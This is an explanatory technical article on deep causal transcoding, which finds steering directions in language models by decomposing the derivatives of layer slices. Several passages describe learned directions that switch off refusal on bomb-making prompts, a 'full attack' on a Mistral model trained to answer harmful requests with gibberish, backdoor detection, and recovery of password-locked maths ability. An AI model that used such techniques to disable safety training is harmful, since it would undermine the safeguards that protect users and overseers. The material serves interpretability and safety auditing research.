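# Finding many interpretable directions at once by decomposing a neural network's derivatives

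## Background: directions, derivatives and tensors

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing its input through a stack of layers. Training produces billions of unlabelled numbers, and much research tries to work out which internal quantities control which behaviours. One approach is to treat everything between two layers as a single function and use calculus to study how its output changes when a small vector is added at the earlier layer. The function's derivatives describe this change for every possible small vector at once. Decomposing them into simple pieces gives pairs of directions. Adding a vector along the first direction at the earlier layer produces a change along the second at the later layer. Some of these additions turn a recognisable behaviour on or off, such as a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.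 In December 2024, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced deep causal transcoding, a method for language models that builds on this idea and learns hundreds of directions in one run.

### The residual stream, and more directions than dimensions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream, for each token position in the text. This vector has 4,096 numbers in the Llama and OLMo models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), and 2,560 in the Gemma model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, then adds it to the current position's vector.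 At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding matrix) turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it.

A common working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If a unit vector $d$ stands for a concept, the dot product $h \cdot d$ of the residual stream $h$ with $d$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues list examples from earlier research, including the part of speech of the current word, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and awareness of being evaluated.

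A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Many researchers suspect that models use far more directions than that, which would mean the directions cannot all be perpendicular. They call this arrangement superposition. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise dot products of $-\tfrac12$, so a vector along one of them also has a component along the other two. This interference is much weaker in high dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude, which a network can tolerate as long as only a few directions are active at a time. Superposition makes a network harder to analyse, because some of the most convenient mathematical tools return only perpendicular directions.

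### Adding a vector, removing a direction

Two edits to the residual stream come up again and again, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes each as a one-line formula for a unit vector $d$:

$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha d \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, steering with $\alpha = 5$ gives $h + 5d = (5, 5)$. For ablation, the component along $d$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and subtracting $2d$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $d$. Steering adds the same vector whatever the stream contains, but ablation removes only the component already present, so it does nothing on text where that component is zero. A search for behaviour that ordinary text never brings out therefore has to start with steering.

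Researchers usually compute steering vectors from labelled examples. In contrastive activation addition, which *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses as a baseline, they collect pairs of prompts, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the differences between the model's internal vectors on the two. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar method on texts in two languages to get a vector that moves the model from one language to the other. These methods work well enough when researchers already know which behaviour to look for.

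### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Suppose the stretch of network between two layers had only two inputs and two outputs. Let $(x, y)$ be the vector added at the earlier layer, and let the change at the later layer be

$$F(x, y) = (\,3x + 4y,\;\; 0.4x - 0.3y + 2xy\,).$$

The Jacobian is the table of first derivatives at zero, with one row per output and one column per input:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0.4 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

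Multiplying $J$ by a push predicts the resulting change well only when the push is small. For a push of $(0.01, 0.01)$, the predicted change is $(0.07, 0.001)$ and the true change is $(0.07, 0.0012)$. For a push of $(1, 1)$, the predicted change is $(7, 0.1)$ and the true change is $(7, 2.1)$.

In a real model with 4,096 numbers per position, the Jacobian of a single layer has about 17 million entries. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* notes that this Jacobian is always the identity matrix plus a correction, because the layer adds its update to its input. If the update were always zero, any change to the input would pass through the layer unchanged.

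Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a matrix's right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which are perpendicular unit inputs, and its left singular vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, which are perpendicular unit outputs. A unit push along $v_i$ produces a change of $\sigma_i u_i$, where $\sigma_i \ge 0$ is the strength of the response. In the example, a unit push along $(0.6, 0.8)$ produces $(5, 0)$, and a unit push along $(0.8, -0.6)$ produces $(0, 0.5)$, so the strengths are 5 and 0.5. No unit push produces a first-order response longer than 5.

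The decomposition also writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$J = 5\,u_1 v_1^\top + 0.5\,u_2 v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A rank-one term is a simple matrix that responds to one input direction, gives zero for any input perpendicular to it, and writes to one output direction. A factor is one such pair of directions together with its strength. Here the first factor alone accounts for nearly all the effect of small pushes.

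### The Hessian and rank-one tensors

The Jacobian misses the $2xy$ term entirely, because that term vanishes when only $x$ or only $y$ moves. Second derivatives pick it up. They form one matrix for each output coordinate:

$$\text{first output: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{second output: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Stacking the two matrices gives a $2 \times 2 \times 2$ array, the Hessian tensor $T$. (A tensor here is an array with any number of indices; a matrix has two.) For a push $\theta$, the second-order part of the change in output $i$ is $\tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\theta_j\theta_k$, which gives back $2xy$ for the second output. Doubling the length of a push doubles the first-order part of the change and quadruples the second-order part, so which part dominates depends on the length of the push.

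Tensors have rank-one terms too. For a Hessian they have the form $\alpha\, u \otimes v \otimes v$, the array whose entry at position $i, j, k$ is $\alpha u_i v_j v_k$. For a push $\theta$, such a term contributes $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(v \cdot \theta)^2$ along $u$, so it squares one dot product and writes the result to one output direction. Since $2xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x-y)^2$, the toy Hessian is a sum of two such terms, each with strength 2. One has the input direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and raises the second output, and the other has $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and lowers it. Writing a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms is called a CP decomposition. The input directions in this example are perpendicular, but the definition doesn't require that, which is a large part of the appeal for anyone who takes superposition seriously.

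A full Hessian tensor for a model of width 4,096 would hold about 69 billion numbers, so practical methods have to work with it without constructing it in full.

### The task, and why sparse autoencoders may fall short

The problem is then to find unit vectors at one layer of a trained model that cause large and coherent changes at a later layer, using a handful of prompts and no labels for which behaviours to look for.

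In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), the predecessor of deep causal transcoding, Mack reports that random vectors of the same length as his learned ones usually changed nothing or produced a dull rephrasing of the model's normal answer. He describes this as a subjective impression from his experiments. If large effects are indeed this rare, a direction with an unusually strong downstream effect is probably one that later layers use.

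"Coherent" can have a fairly exact meaning when one averages derivatives over many contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length of the averaged Jacobian's response to a unit push equals the average size of the individual responses multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor measures how well the responses agree across later token positions, and the other measures how well they agree across contexts. For example, if a push raises an output in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, its average effect on that output is zero.

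The search should also cover directions that never activate on the available data. For example, somebody may have trained a backdoor into a model, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no text that produces the behaviour, so they cannot build contrasting pairs of prompts, but they can still add vectors to the residual stream and observe the effects. If adding a vector produces a behaviour, this shows that the network can be made to behave that way. Showing that it ever does so without the added vector requires separate evidence.

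The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the best-known tool for finding directions without labels, seems poorly suited to finding directions that matter only outside its training data. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. For example, in *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) train dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries on a model of width 2,304, with between 40 and 640 entries active per token. An SAE is trained to reconstruct vectors recorded on ordinary text. A direction that no training text activates adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so a dictionary entry for it would not reduce that error. Mack argues that training may therefore lead SAEs to ignore such directions. He regards the two approaches as complementary, with SAEs supplying a broad catalogue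 of what is active across a large body of text.

Even a direction that does activate can contribute too little variance to matter much for reconstruction. Ostrow and colleagues construct a two-dimensional case in which the first direction has the same downstream effect in every context, while the second has an effect of equal size whose sign flips at random between contexts. The averaged Jacobian therefore keeps only the first. If ordinary activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first carries about 1% of the total variance. The example was meant for the Jacobian lens, but the same arithmetic applies to an autoencoder, which could drop the first direction and still reconstruct 99% of the variance.

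Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues try a partial remedy, projecting activations onto the leading singular directions of an averaged Jacobian before training the SAE. On one standard benchmark, this slightly helped their own SAE design when very few features were allowed, but did not appear to help when more were allowed. A projection also cannot supply activations that never occurred. All of this is reasoning from the training objective, not a measurement of how many important directions a given SAE misses.

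### A short chronology

Researchers used derivatives to find interpretable directions in image models before language models. In 2018, Ramesh and colleagues found that singular vectors of an image generator's Jacobian gave a small number of interpretable controls. In April 2024, Mack introduced unsupervised steering vectors for language models, learned one at a time by gradient ascent on the size of the downstream change. Deep causal transcoding, introduced in December 2024, treats the search as a decomposition of derivatives, including higher-order ones, and learns the directions in parallel.

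Other researchers have used the Jacobian differently. In February 2025, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trained a pair of SAEs on the input and output of one component of a transformer layer, with a penalty that pushes most entries of the Jacobian between the two sparse codes towards zero. In May 2025, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* used a variant of the whole Jacobian for steering. The method computes this matrix once, on a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a new sentence, and adds the result to the model's internal vectors, which shifts the continuation towards the topic of the bridge.

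Anthropic announced the Jacobian lens on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The lens averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the last one over a thousand prompts, then combines the average with the unembedding matrix to get a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each direction is therefore labelled with a token, and the basic version covers only concepts that a single token can express, whereas deep causal transcoding starts with no list of concepts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, later compared such directions across 45 models and used them as steering vectors. A rotation fitted on some words could map the vectors for other words from one language model to another, with 92% of the steering effect that an unrestricted linear map achieved.

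## Choosing the layers, the prompts and the function to differentiate

The toy function in the previous section had a formula. For a language model, the function has to come from running the model, and the results differ for every prompt and token position. Defining the function therefore requires choosing how to combine these results, as well as the layers where the slice begins and ends.

### The slice function

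Mack runs the model on a small set of prompts, once as normal and once with a vector $\theta$ added to the residual stream at the source layer $s$. Let $h_{p,i}(\theta)$ be the residual stream at the target layer $t$, at token position $i$ of prompt $p$. The slice function is the average change over all prompts and positions:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\,i}\,\big[\,h_{p,i}(\theta) - h_{p,i}(0)\,\big]$$

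For a model of width 4,096, $\Delta$ maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers, regardless of the number or length of the prompts. It doesn't depend on the layers after $t$, so they don't need to be computed.

Since layers only add to the stream, $\Delta(\theta)$ is $\theta$ plus the average change in what the slice's layers add. If none of those layers responds to $\theta$, then $\Delta(\theta) = \theta$. Such a direction gives a response of length 1 in the Jacobian and zero in the higher derivatives.

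It is convenient to keep $\theta$ at unit length and write the length of the added vector separately, as the scale $R$, so that $\Delta_R(\theta) = \Delta(R\theta)$. (How to choose $R$ is the subject of a later section.) The deep causal transcoder (DCT) is a network with one hidden layer that approximates this function:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell$$

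Each term is one factor, which takes the dot product of $\theta$ with the input direction $v_\ell$, applies the activation function $\sigma$, and multiplies the output direction $u_\ell$ by the result and by a strength $\alpha_\ell \ge 0$. Mack tries $\sigma(x) = x$, $\sigma(x) = x^2$ and $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$, which give the linear, quadratic and exponential DCTs. He usually uses $m = 512$ factors.

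### Fitting by matching derivatives

Let $T^{(k)}$ be the tensor of $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ at zero, so that $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian and $T^{(2)}$ the Hessian tensor, and let $\hat T^{(k)}$ be the same thing for the fitted network. The loss compares them order by order:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, \big\| R^k\, T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)} \big\|^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The factor $R^k$ appears because the $k$-th derivative of $\Delta(R\theta)$ is $R^k$ times that of $\Delta(\theta)$.

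The toy function shows how $R$ affects this sum. The squared entries of its Jacobian add up to 25.25 and those of its Hessian to 8. Before any fitting, with every $\alpha_\ell$ at zero, the Jacobian term is $25.25R^2$ and the Hessian term is $\tfrac12 \cdot 8R^4 = 4R^4$. At $R = 1$ these are 25.25 and 4, so the quality of the fit depends mostly on the Jacobian. At $R = 3$ they are 227.25 and 324, so the Hessian matters more than the Jacobian.

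The activation function determines which terms the fit can affect. A linear network has no second or higher derivatives, so changing its directions changes only the Jacobian term. A quadratic network affects only the Hessian term. With an exponential activation, the $k$-th derivative of $e^{v\cdot\theta} - 1$ at zero is $v \otimes \cdots \otimes v$, with $k$ copies of $v$, so the same pair of directions has to account for the slice's behaviour at every order.

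Steering uses vectors of substantial length, but derivatives at zero directly describe $\Delta$ only near zero. They also determine $\Delta$ at distance $R$ if its Taylor series converges that far, as Mack's theorem about the exponential loss assumes. This assumption could fail. For instance, a gate that stayed exactly flat up to some threshold would have no nonzero derivatives at zero, so the loss would not reflect it. In practice, the algorithm for exponential DCTs avoids some of this problem by computing its gradients at distance $R$.

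### Why random samples are a poor substitute

Fitting $\hat\Delta$ by ordinary supervised learning would mean drawing many random unit vectors $\theta$, running the slice on each, and adjusting $\hat\Delta$ until its outputs match the slice's. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly every sample would be wasted, because a random vector's dot product with a factor's input direction $v$ is typically only 1/64. The factor would get about 1.6% of the input that a push straight along $v$ would give it. If its response is quadratic, its output would be about 1/4,096 of the full value. The chance that a random vector has a dot product of even 0.5 with $v$ is below $10^{-250}$.

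Mack also cites a discouraging 2017 result by Ge and colleagues on an easier version of the problem, in which the true directions are exactly perpendicular, the fitted network has the right number of hidden units, and each gate is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, still fails to recover the directions.

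Differentiation provides much more information per run than a random probe, which tests a single direction. For a chosen output direction $u$, one backward pass through the slice gives the exact sensitivity of the change along $u$ to all 4,096 coordinates of the vector added at layer $s$. This is the same operation used to train neural networks. The linear and exponential DCTs need only first derivatives of this kind, and the quadratic DCT also needs second derivatives along chosen directions.

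### Shallow circuits in a deep slice

Mack models ten transformer layers as a network with one hidden layer. This looks like a poor model, but he defends it with a hypothesis about how language models produce the behaviours people care about, which he calls the principle of persistent shallow circuits.

Mack gives a hypothetical example of how refusal might work. A component at one layer writes a direction meaning "the user is asking for harmful information" into the residual stream. Several layers later, another component reads that direction, passes it through a nonlinear gate, and writes a direction meaning "refuse this request". The circuit spans many layers but has only two steps. Adding a vector along the first direction at layer $s$ imitates the first step, and if the second step happens before layer $t$, its result appears in $\Delta$. Mack suggests that backdoors may work similarly,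 with a "trigger is present" direction leading to a "produce the backdoored behaviour" direction.

If many behaviours work this way, their circuits contribute separate terms to the slice function:

$$\Delta_R(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} f_\ell(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell + \varepsilon(\theta)$$

Each $f_\ell$ is some one-dimensional gate, and $\varepsilon$ collects whatever needs more than one step. The DCT replaces the unknown gates with a single fixed activation function. The hope is that $\varepsilon$ is small, especially after averaging over prompts and positions, so that the fitted directions are close to the true ones. Mack tests this by checking how the learned directions change the model's behaviour. He does not measure how much of $\Delta$ the fitted network reproduces, so his results don't show how large $\varepsilon$ is. He also found that ablating output directions at layer 20 undid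 refusal less effectively than ablating input directions at layer 10. One explanation he offers is that the output directions capture side effects of the decision to refuse. If so, reading the output direction in the example as "refuse this request" would be too simple.

The hypothesis also explains why the slice should be deep. Between two neighbouring layers, a network probably computes many intermediate quantities, most of which may never matter later. Mack cites 2018 work by Arora and colleagues for the observation that the effect of a random vector added at one layer of a deep network quickly fades over the following layers. Suppose two effects start at the same size, but the unimportant one shrinks by a fifth at every layer while the important one keeps its size. After one layer, the unimportant effect is 80% as large as the important one. After ten layers it is 11% as large, so a search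 for large effects will mostly find the important directions.

But a longer slice takes more time to run and differentiate. The model may also erase a direction partway through and reuse it for something else, in which case the change at layer $t$ no longer reflects the added vector's original meaning. Multi-step computation builds up with depth too, so $\varepsilon$ may grow beyond what a one-hidden-layer network can approximate.

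### Which layers

For his main experiments, Mack used Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, a 32-layer chat model from Alibaba, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. This range misses any circuit whose second step comes at layer 25. Shifting the range later to include layer 25 would miss circuits whose second step comes before the new source layer.

To see whether ten layers would be enough in a deeper model, Mack tried the same layers, 10 to 20, in Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers. He trained on a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions, and again found directions that made the model compliant and others that led it into games and role-play. One direction made it interpret everything in terms of music theory, so that a "bomb" became slang for a powerful chord. If a fixed number of layers keeps working as models get deeper, larger models need more parallel computation but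 no more sequential steps. The evidence is thin. Mack says it comes from a couple of hours of experiments and some earlier tinkering on deep models, and he judged the results by reading completions.

The source layer may need more attention than the span. Mack also worked with a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct whose safety training was meant to make it respond to harmful requests with gibberish. He kept the ten-layer span, trained a DCT from each of several source layers, and read the outputs for the 32 highest-scoring directions from each. Layer 5 looked the most promising because some of its directions got the model to give a coherent recipe for an ice-cream bombe, so he used that layer for the full attack. Anyone using the method on a new model should probably try a few source layers.

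Some evidence also suggests that depth isn't the decisive factor. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for features with Jacobians in 2024 and had less success on language models than Ramesh and colleagues had on image generators. Bushnaq's group mainly used adjacent layers, which fits Mack's argument for deep slices, but they got much the same results with Jacobians from every layer to the final one. This suggests that lengthening the slice is not enough by itself, though it does not refute Mack's argument because the methods differ in other ways. Mack's comparisons don't separate the effect of depth from that of the decomposition either, because he varied the activation function and kept the span at ten layers.

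### Which prompts, and how to combine them

Eight to twelve prompts seem to be enough. Mack trained on between 2 and 16 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and saw no clear gain in compliance beyond 12. This is a tiny dataset for machine learning, but each prompt supplies much more than one data point because it defines a complete slice function, with its own Jacobian and higher derivatives. Further prompts help to separate directions that work in general from those that exploit a quirk of one prompt.

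The prompts also determine which circuits the search can easily reach. To look for directions that switch off refusal, Mack used requests that the model would refuse. To recover mathematical ability from a model trained to answer badly unless given a password, he used eight mathematics questions. In both cases, the prompts gave the model a chance to produce the behaviour he was looking for, but contained no example of it.

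To combine the prompts, a DCT averages the changes across them and then looks for directions that make the average large. Mack's earlier method instead averaged the squared lengths of the changes, which amounts to concatenating the changes into one long vector of $n \times 4{,}096$ numbers for $n$ prompts. Suppose adding some vector produces a change of length 1 on each of eight prompts. If all eight changes point the same way, their average has length 1. If they are mutually perpendicular, the average has length $1/\sqrt8 \approx 0.35$, and if they cancel in pairs, it is zero. The concatenated vector has the same length in all three cases.

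Averaging favours directions that have the same effect across prompts, whereas concatenation keeps those whose effect depends on the prompt. Mack expects concatenation to find a more diverse set of directions that generalise slightly less well, but he hasn't compared the two systematically. Someone who wants a catalogue of possible behaviours might prefer to concatenate.

### How far Jacobians agree across inputs and layers

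Averaging $\Delta$ over prompts also averages its Jacobian, and the average is informative only if the individual Jacobians have something in common. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how similar a single transformer layer's Jacobians are across inputs. They computed the layer's Jacobian at the last token position for 50 inputs and compared every pair.

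Their score uses only the $m$ strongest output directions of each Jacobian (here $m$ is a cut-off, unrelated to the number of factors in a DCT). For Jacobians $W$ and $X$, let the columns of $U_W$ and $U_X$ be these directions, and let the diagonal matrices $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_X$ hold their strengths. Then

$$\text{sim}(W, X) = \frac{\|A\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|\,\|\Sigma_X\|}, \qquad A = (U_W \Sigma_W)^\top\, U_X \Sigma_X,$$

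where $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$. The score runs from 0 to 1. With $m = 1$, it is just the absolute dot product of the two leading output directions, so 0.8 would mean an angle of about 37 degrees and 0.5 an angle of 60.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the score for unrelated inputs reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the score was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. The researchers saw the same general pattern in three other models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. When they mixed programming prompts with Japanese text or with adversarial prompts, agreement between Jacobians was higher within each kind of prompt than between kinds, though some agreement remained between kinds.

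These numbers are only moderately reassuring for a DCT. Layers 10 to 20 of a 32-layer model lie in the middle, where agreement was weakest. The score also does not measure second derivatives, and it compares output directions, whereas steering depends on input directions. Still, the results favour a training set of similar prompts, such as Mack's harmful instructions, over a broad mixture.

Some practical evidence suggests that one Jacobian can replace many. Skifstad and colleagues built a steering method that computes each layer's Jacobian once, at the average activation over a set of example prompts, and reuses it on every new input. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%, compared with 0.66% for a simpler controller that aimed at the same targets without using Jacobians. The Jacobian-based method also measures its remaining error at every layer and corrects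 for it, so it probably tolerates a slightly wrong Jacobian better than a single fixed steering vector would.

The 2026 measurements compare inputs within one layer. How the layers of a slice combine depends instead on how well one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions. If ten layers all amplify the same direction by a factor of 1.2, the slice amplifies it by $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, but if each layer amplifies a different direction, the slice's strongest directions may not resemble those of any single layer. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) introduced a way to measure this match. It builds a comparison matrix from one layer's Jacobian and the singular vectors of another's, and the matrix is nearly diagonal when the two Jacobians' singular vectors match. The same method can compare output directions with input directions,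 and one token position with another, which is relevant to averaging over positions.

Both measurements concern single layers, so they are indirect evidence about a ten-layer slice. One can test a learned direction $v$ directly by computing the slice's first-order response to $v$ separately on each prompt and checking whether the responses point the same way. This takes one forward pass per prompt.

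## Decomposing the first derivative: singular vectors of the Jacobian

The linear DCT is the simplest of the three to fit. Fitting it means writing the slice's Jacobian $J$ as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$J \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell v_\ell^\top$$

The scale $R$ drops out, because doubling it just doubles every strength.

Many different sums of rank-one terms add up to the same matrix. Mack picks one by assuming that the input directions are perpendicular to one another, and that the output directions are too. Under that assumption the best fit is the singular value decomposition, and the procedure is short:

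1. Compute $J$ at $\theta = 0$, averaging over the prompts and token positions.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Take the right singular vectors as the input directions $v_\ell$, the left singular vectors as the output directions $u_\ell$, and the singular values as the strengths $\alpha_\ell$. Keep the $m$ strongest.

Step 3 of Mack's pseudocode swaps the two labels, although his version that needs less computation, described next, labels them correctly. Both kinds of vector have the same length, 4,096 entries in a model of that width, so code that copied the mistake would run without an error but add target-layer directions at the source layer.

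### Cheaper routes to the leading directions

Computing $J$ in full takes one backward pass per output coordinate, or 4,096 passes at that width. Mack's shortcut is to multiply the slice's output by a random matrix $W$ with only 32 rows and differentiate the result, which takes 32 backward passes and gives the $32 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $WJ$. If $w$ is one row of $W$, the matching row of $WJ$ is

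$$w^\top J = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(w \cdot u_i)\, v_i^\top .$$

Each row of $WJ$ is therefore a random mixture of the right singular vectors of $J$, in which those with larger singular values tend to get larger weights. The right singular vectors of $WJ$ serve as approximate input directions. Forward-mode differentiation computes $Jv$ directly, so it gives the output direction for each of them with one more pass.

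A matrix with 32 rows has at most 32 singular vectors of non-zero strength. If $m$ is 512, the other 480 input directions are arbitrary vectors perpendicular to those 32. This matters less for the quadratic and exponential DCTs, where Mack uses the result only as a starting point.

Mack reports that the shortcut often gave more useful directions than the exact SVD, and he takes this as further evidence that a model's features are not perpendicular. This inference is weak, because the shortcut relaxes the perpendicularity constraint only for the output directions and still makes the input directions exactly perpendicular. If the constraint explains the difference, the problem seems to be in applying it to the output directions.

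Power iteration is another way to avoid computing the whole matrix. It starts from a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $J^\top J v$, rescaled to unit length. Since $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$ and $J^\top u_i = \sigma_i v_i$, each round multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ before rescaling, so the strongest direction soon dominates. The $2 \times 2$ Jacobian from the background section had strengths 5 and 0.5. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the components along its two right singular vectors are 0.6 and 0.8. Without rescaling, they become 15 and 0.2 after one round, then 375 and 0.05 after two. Convergence is much slower when the strengths are close. With strengths of 5 and 4.5, the stronger direction would need 22 rounds to gain a factor of 100 on the weaker one.

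Backpropagation gives $J^\top u$ for any $u$. Since $v \cdot (J^\top u)$ is linear in $u$, its gradient with respect to $u$ is $Jv$, which a second backward pass computes. A third backward pass, starting from $Jv$, gives $J^\top J v$. Each round therefore needs one forward pass and three backward passes, without storing $J$.

One could find further directions one at a time, removing each from the search once it is known. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, considered this and rejected it as too slow, since $k$ directions with $T$ rounds each take $kT$ rounds in sequence. They also noted that an error in the first direction spoils the second. Block power iteration runs all $k$ together:

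1. Start with $k$ random perpendicular vectors.
2. Multiply each by $J^\top J$.
3. Make them perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its components along the earlier ones. Otherwise they would all drift towards $v_1$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the space that the vectors span stops changing.
5. Collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$ and find the eigenvectors of the small matrix $V^\top J^\top J V$. These say how to rotate the columns into individual singular vectors (a Rayleigh–Ritz step).

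Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use this algorithm in a method they call Power Steering, which they say takes roughly as much computation as 15 forward passes per pair of layers. *Power Steering*, a longer write-up of the method, bases that figure on five rounds of three passes each, and reports convergence in under five rounds for every model and layer pair tried. The figure appears to count the 12 vectors per layer pair as one batch, so the total computation still grows with $k$. Covering every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B for a single prompt takes about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. Ayyub and Strand report that the resulting vectors steer nearly as well as those from Mack's earlier nonlinear search.

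Their Jacobian differs slightly from the one for a linear DCT. It keeps a separate set of outputs for every token position instead of averaging over positions.

The SVD also does not determine the sign of each pair, because $uv^\top = (-u)(-v)^\top$. When steering, adding $v$ and adding $-v$ are different interventions. *Power Steering* included only one sign of each vector in its map of the model and may have missed useful directions, since many vectors had a strong effect with only one sign.

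### A toy slice with two overlapping features

Suppose a slice contains exactly two circuits of the kind Mack hypothesises, with equal strengths and exponential gates:

$$\Delta(\theta) = (e^{v_1 \cdot \theta} - 1)\,u_1 + (e^{v_2 \cdot \theta} - 1)\,u_2, \qquad v_1 \cdot v_2 = c$$

All four vectors have unit length, the output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the input directions. For example, $v_1$ might make a model refuse and $v_2$ might make it answer in French. An exponential DCT with two factors could represent this slice perfectly, so any failure to find $v_1$ and $v_2$ comes from the fitting method.

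At $\theta = 0$ the derivative of $e^x - 1$ is 1, which gives

$$J = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top, \qquad J^\top J = v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top .$$

Multiplying the sum and the difference of the input directions by $J^\top J$ gives

$$J^\top J\,(v_1 + v_2) = (1 + c)(v_1 + v_2), \qquad J^\top J\,(v_1 - v_2) = (1 - c)(v_1 - v_2).$$

So the right singular vectors are $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 - v_2$, rescaled to unit length, and the squared singular values are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. The left singular vectors are $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$. Neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ is a right singular vector unless $c = 0$. Even then, the two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$ are an equally valid choice.

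The mixing would show up in the model's behaviour. With $c = 0.5$ and a push of length 3 along $v_1$, the response is 19.1 in the refusal direction and 3.5 in the French direction. Along the leading singular vector, the response is 12.4 in both directions, so the model refuses in French. The other singular vector pushes the model weakly towards refusal (3.5) and slightly away from French ($-0.8$). Reversing its sign gives $-0.8$ for refusal and 3.5 for French.

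A better algorithm for decomposing $J$ would not help, because $J$ doesn't contain the missing information. For any angle $\varphi$, let

$$v_1' = \cos\varphi\, v_1 + \sin\varphi\, v_2, \qquad v_2' = -\sin\varphi\, v_1 + \cos\varphi\, v_2,$$

and mix $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the same way. Then $u_1' v_1'^\top + u_2' v_2'^\top$ is the same matrix $J$ for every $\varphi$. Requiring perpendicular input directions selects $\varphi = 45°$, and the true features are at $\varphi = 0$. Higher derivatives can tell these cases apart, which is Mack's reason for using them.

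This example is unusually hard because the two circuits are equally strong. Suppose instead that the first circuit is twice as strong as the second and the features are nearly perpendicular, with $c = 0.1$. The leading singular vector is then within 2 degrees of $v_1$, and the other is within 8 degrees of $v_2$. With equal strengths and the same $c$, the leading singular vector is 42 degrees from both features. The SVD may therefore recover a few directions reasonably well when they are much stronger than the rest, but recover many directions of similar strength poorly.

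### What the SVD does guarantee

If the singular values are all distinct, the singular vectors are unique apart from their signs. They are also fairly robust to noise. Suppose the measured Jacobian is $J + E$, where $E$ is some error. Roughly stated, a theorem that Wedin proved in 1972 bounds the sine of the angle through which a singular vector turns by the size of $E$ divided by the gap between that vector's singular value and its neighbours. The size of $E$ here is the length of its largest output for a unit-length input.

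In a slice, $E$ is the Jacobian of the remainder $\varepsilon$, the part of the computation that takes more than one step. The theorem's bound holds for any small $E$, even the worst possible one, so the error doesn't need to be random. Mack considers this kind of worst-case guarantee desirable for safety work.

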